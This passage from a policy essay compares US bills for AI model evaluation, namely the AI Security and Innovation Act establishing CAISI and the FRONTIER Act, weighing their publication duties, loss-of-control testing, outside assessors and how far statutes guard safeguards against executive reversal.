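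The assessors would reduce the harm secrecy does to the science, because somebody outside the NSA could find its mistakes. They already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. They depend on the government, though, and several already work with the agencies whose standards they would check. The published criteria would make it harder to give a favoured company early access without explanation, but the public still wouldn't see any test results.

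The AI Security and Innovation Act is the bill in Congress that comes closest to creating a civilian institute with a classified annex. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Before voting, the committee amended the bill's main text, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). As submitted, that text would establish CAISI by law inside NIST as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The centre would evaluate both American and foreign models and could run classified tests under voluntary agreements. It would have $20 million a year, twice its current allocation, if Congress appropriated the money.

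The bill's publication rules are weak. The director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to. The centre would need a company's consent to release information the company had given it, but wouldn't need consent to publish tests of a Chinese model that anyone can download. Depending on how lawyers read "information", the bill could make permanent the imbalance between CAISI's reports on Chinese and American models. For voluntary tests, the bill lists the risks of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It neither requires nor rules out tests for loss of control.

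The FRONTIER Act is stronger on both points, though it relies on companies and private assessors instead of government testers. It counts a model "evading control" as a form of catastrophic risk and makes loss of control a reportable incident. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and redacted versions of their annual audits. The largest would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Khlaaf and West think this kind of decision should belong to democratic politics, but the bill would give much of it to private organisations.

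| Safeguard | Cost it would reduce | How far the proposals go |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian home with a classified annex | Weaker accountability | The science committee's bill provides it |
| Publication by default | Secrecy | The FRONTIER Act requires it of companies, with redactions |
| Published test criteria | Secrecy | The Federation of American Scientists wants criteria for trusted partners only |
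| Independent checks | Secrecy and weaker accountability | Research centres, or auditors of companies |
| Reports to the legislature | Weaker accountability | Egan and colleagues and both bills include them |
| Duty to test domestic models for loss of control | Tests aimed at adversaries | The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but through private assessors |

None of these safeguards does much about the race with China. Egan and colleagues come closest by suggesting that the United States discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries. The American and Chinese governments began such discussions a year later.

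### What would a statute change?

The obvious objection is that a government can remove safeguards that exist only in orders and agreements, whether it or its predecessor wrote them. Trump did this to Biden's AI directives, and his own administration told CAISI to stop publishing assessments less than a year after requesting some.

A statute would make such changes slower and more public. The White House could not abolish an institute that Congress had established, and it would have trouble reassigning duties that the law gave the institute's director. If the law required the director to publish, an instruction to stop would be illegal. The science committee's text uses "may" rather than "shall", so it would leave the White House free to do what it did in June 2026, and it would expire after five years.

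Statutory procedures could also have helped Anthropic and the public in the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the reasons and send the order to Congress. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and then in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The government might still try to use export controls for a different stated reason, as it could have in June.

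Laws don't guarantee money or competent leadership. American cybersecurity policy has always had the security label, and Congress created a commission to improve it. The commission's successor project, CSC 2.0 (2025), found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully carried out had since lost that status. It warned about underinvestment and staff turnover, and noted cuts to science programmes and a lack of stable leadership at important agencies. CAISI's small budget and rapid changes of director are similar problems, and a statute alone would not have solved them.

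A statute is also hard to get. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. On the figures in Lau and colleagues, overriding a veto would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. The state laws have the advantage that no president can repeal them. In Britain, by contrast, a government with a solid majority could fairly quickly give AISI a statutory duty to publish and report to Parliament. A later government could repeal that duty just as fast, though it would need a public vote to do so.
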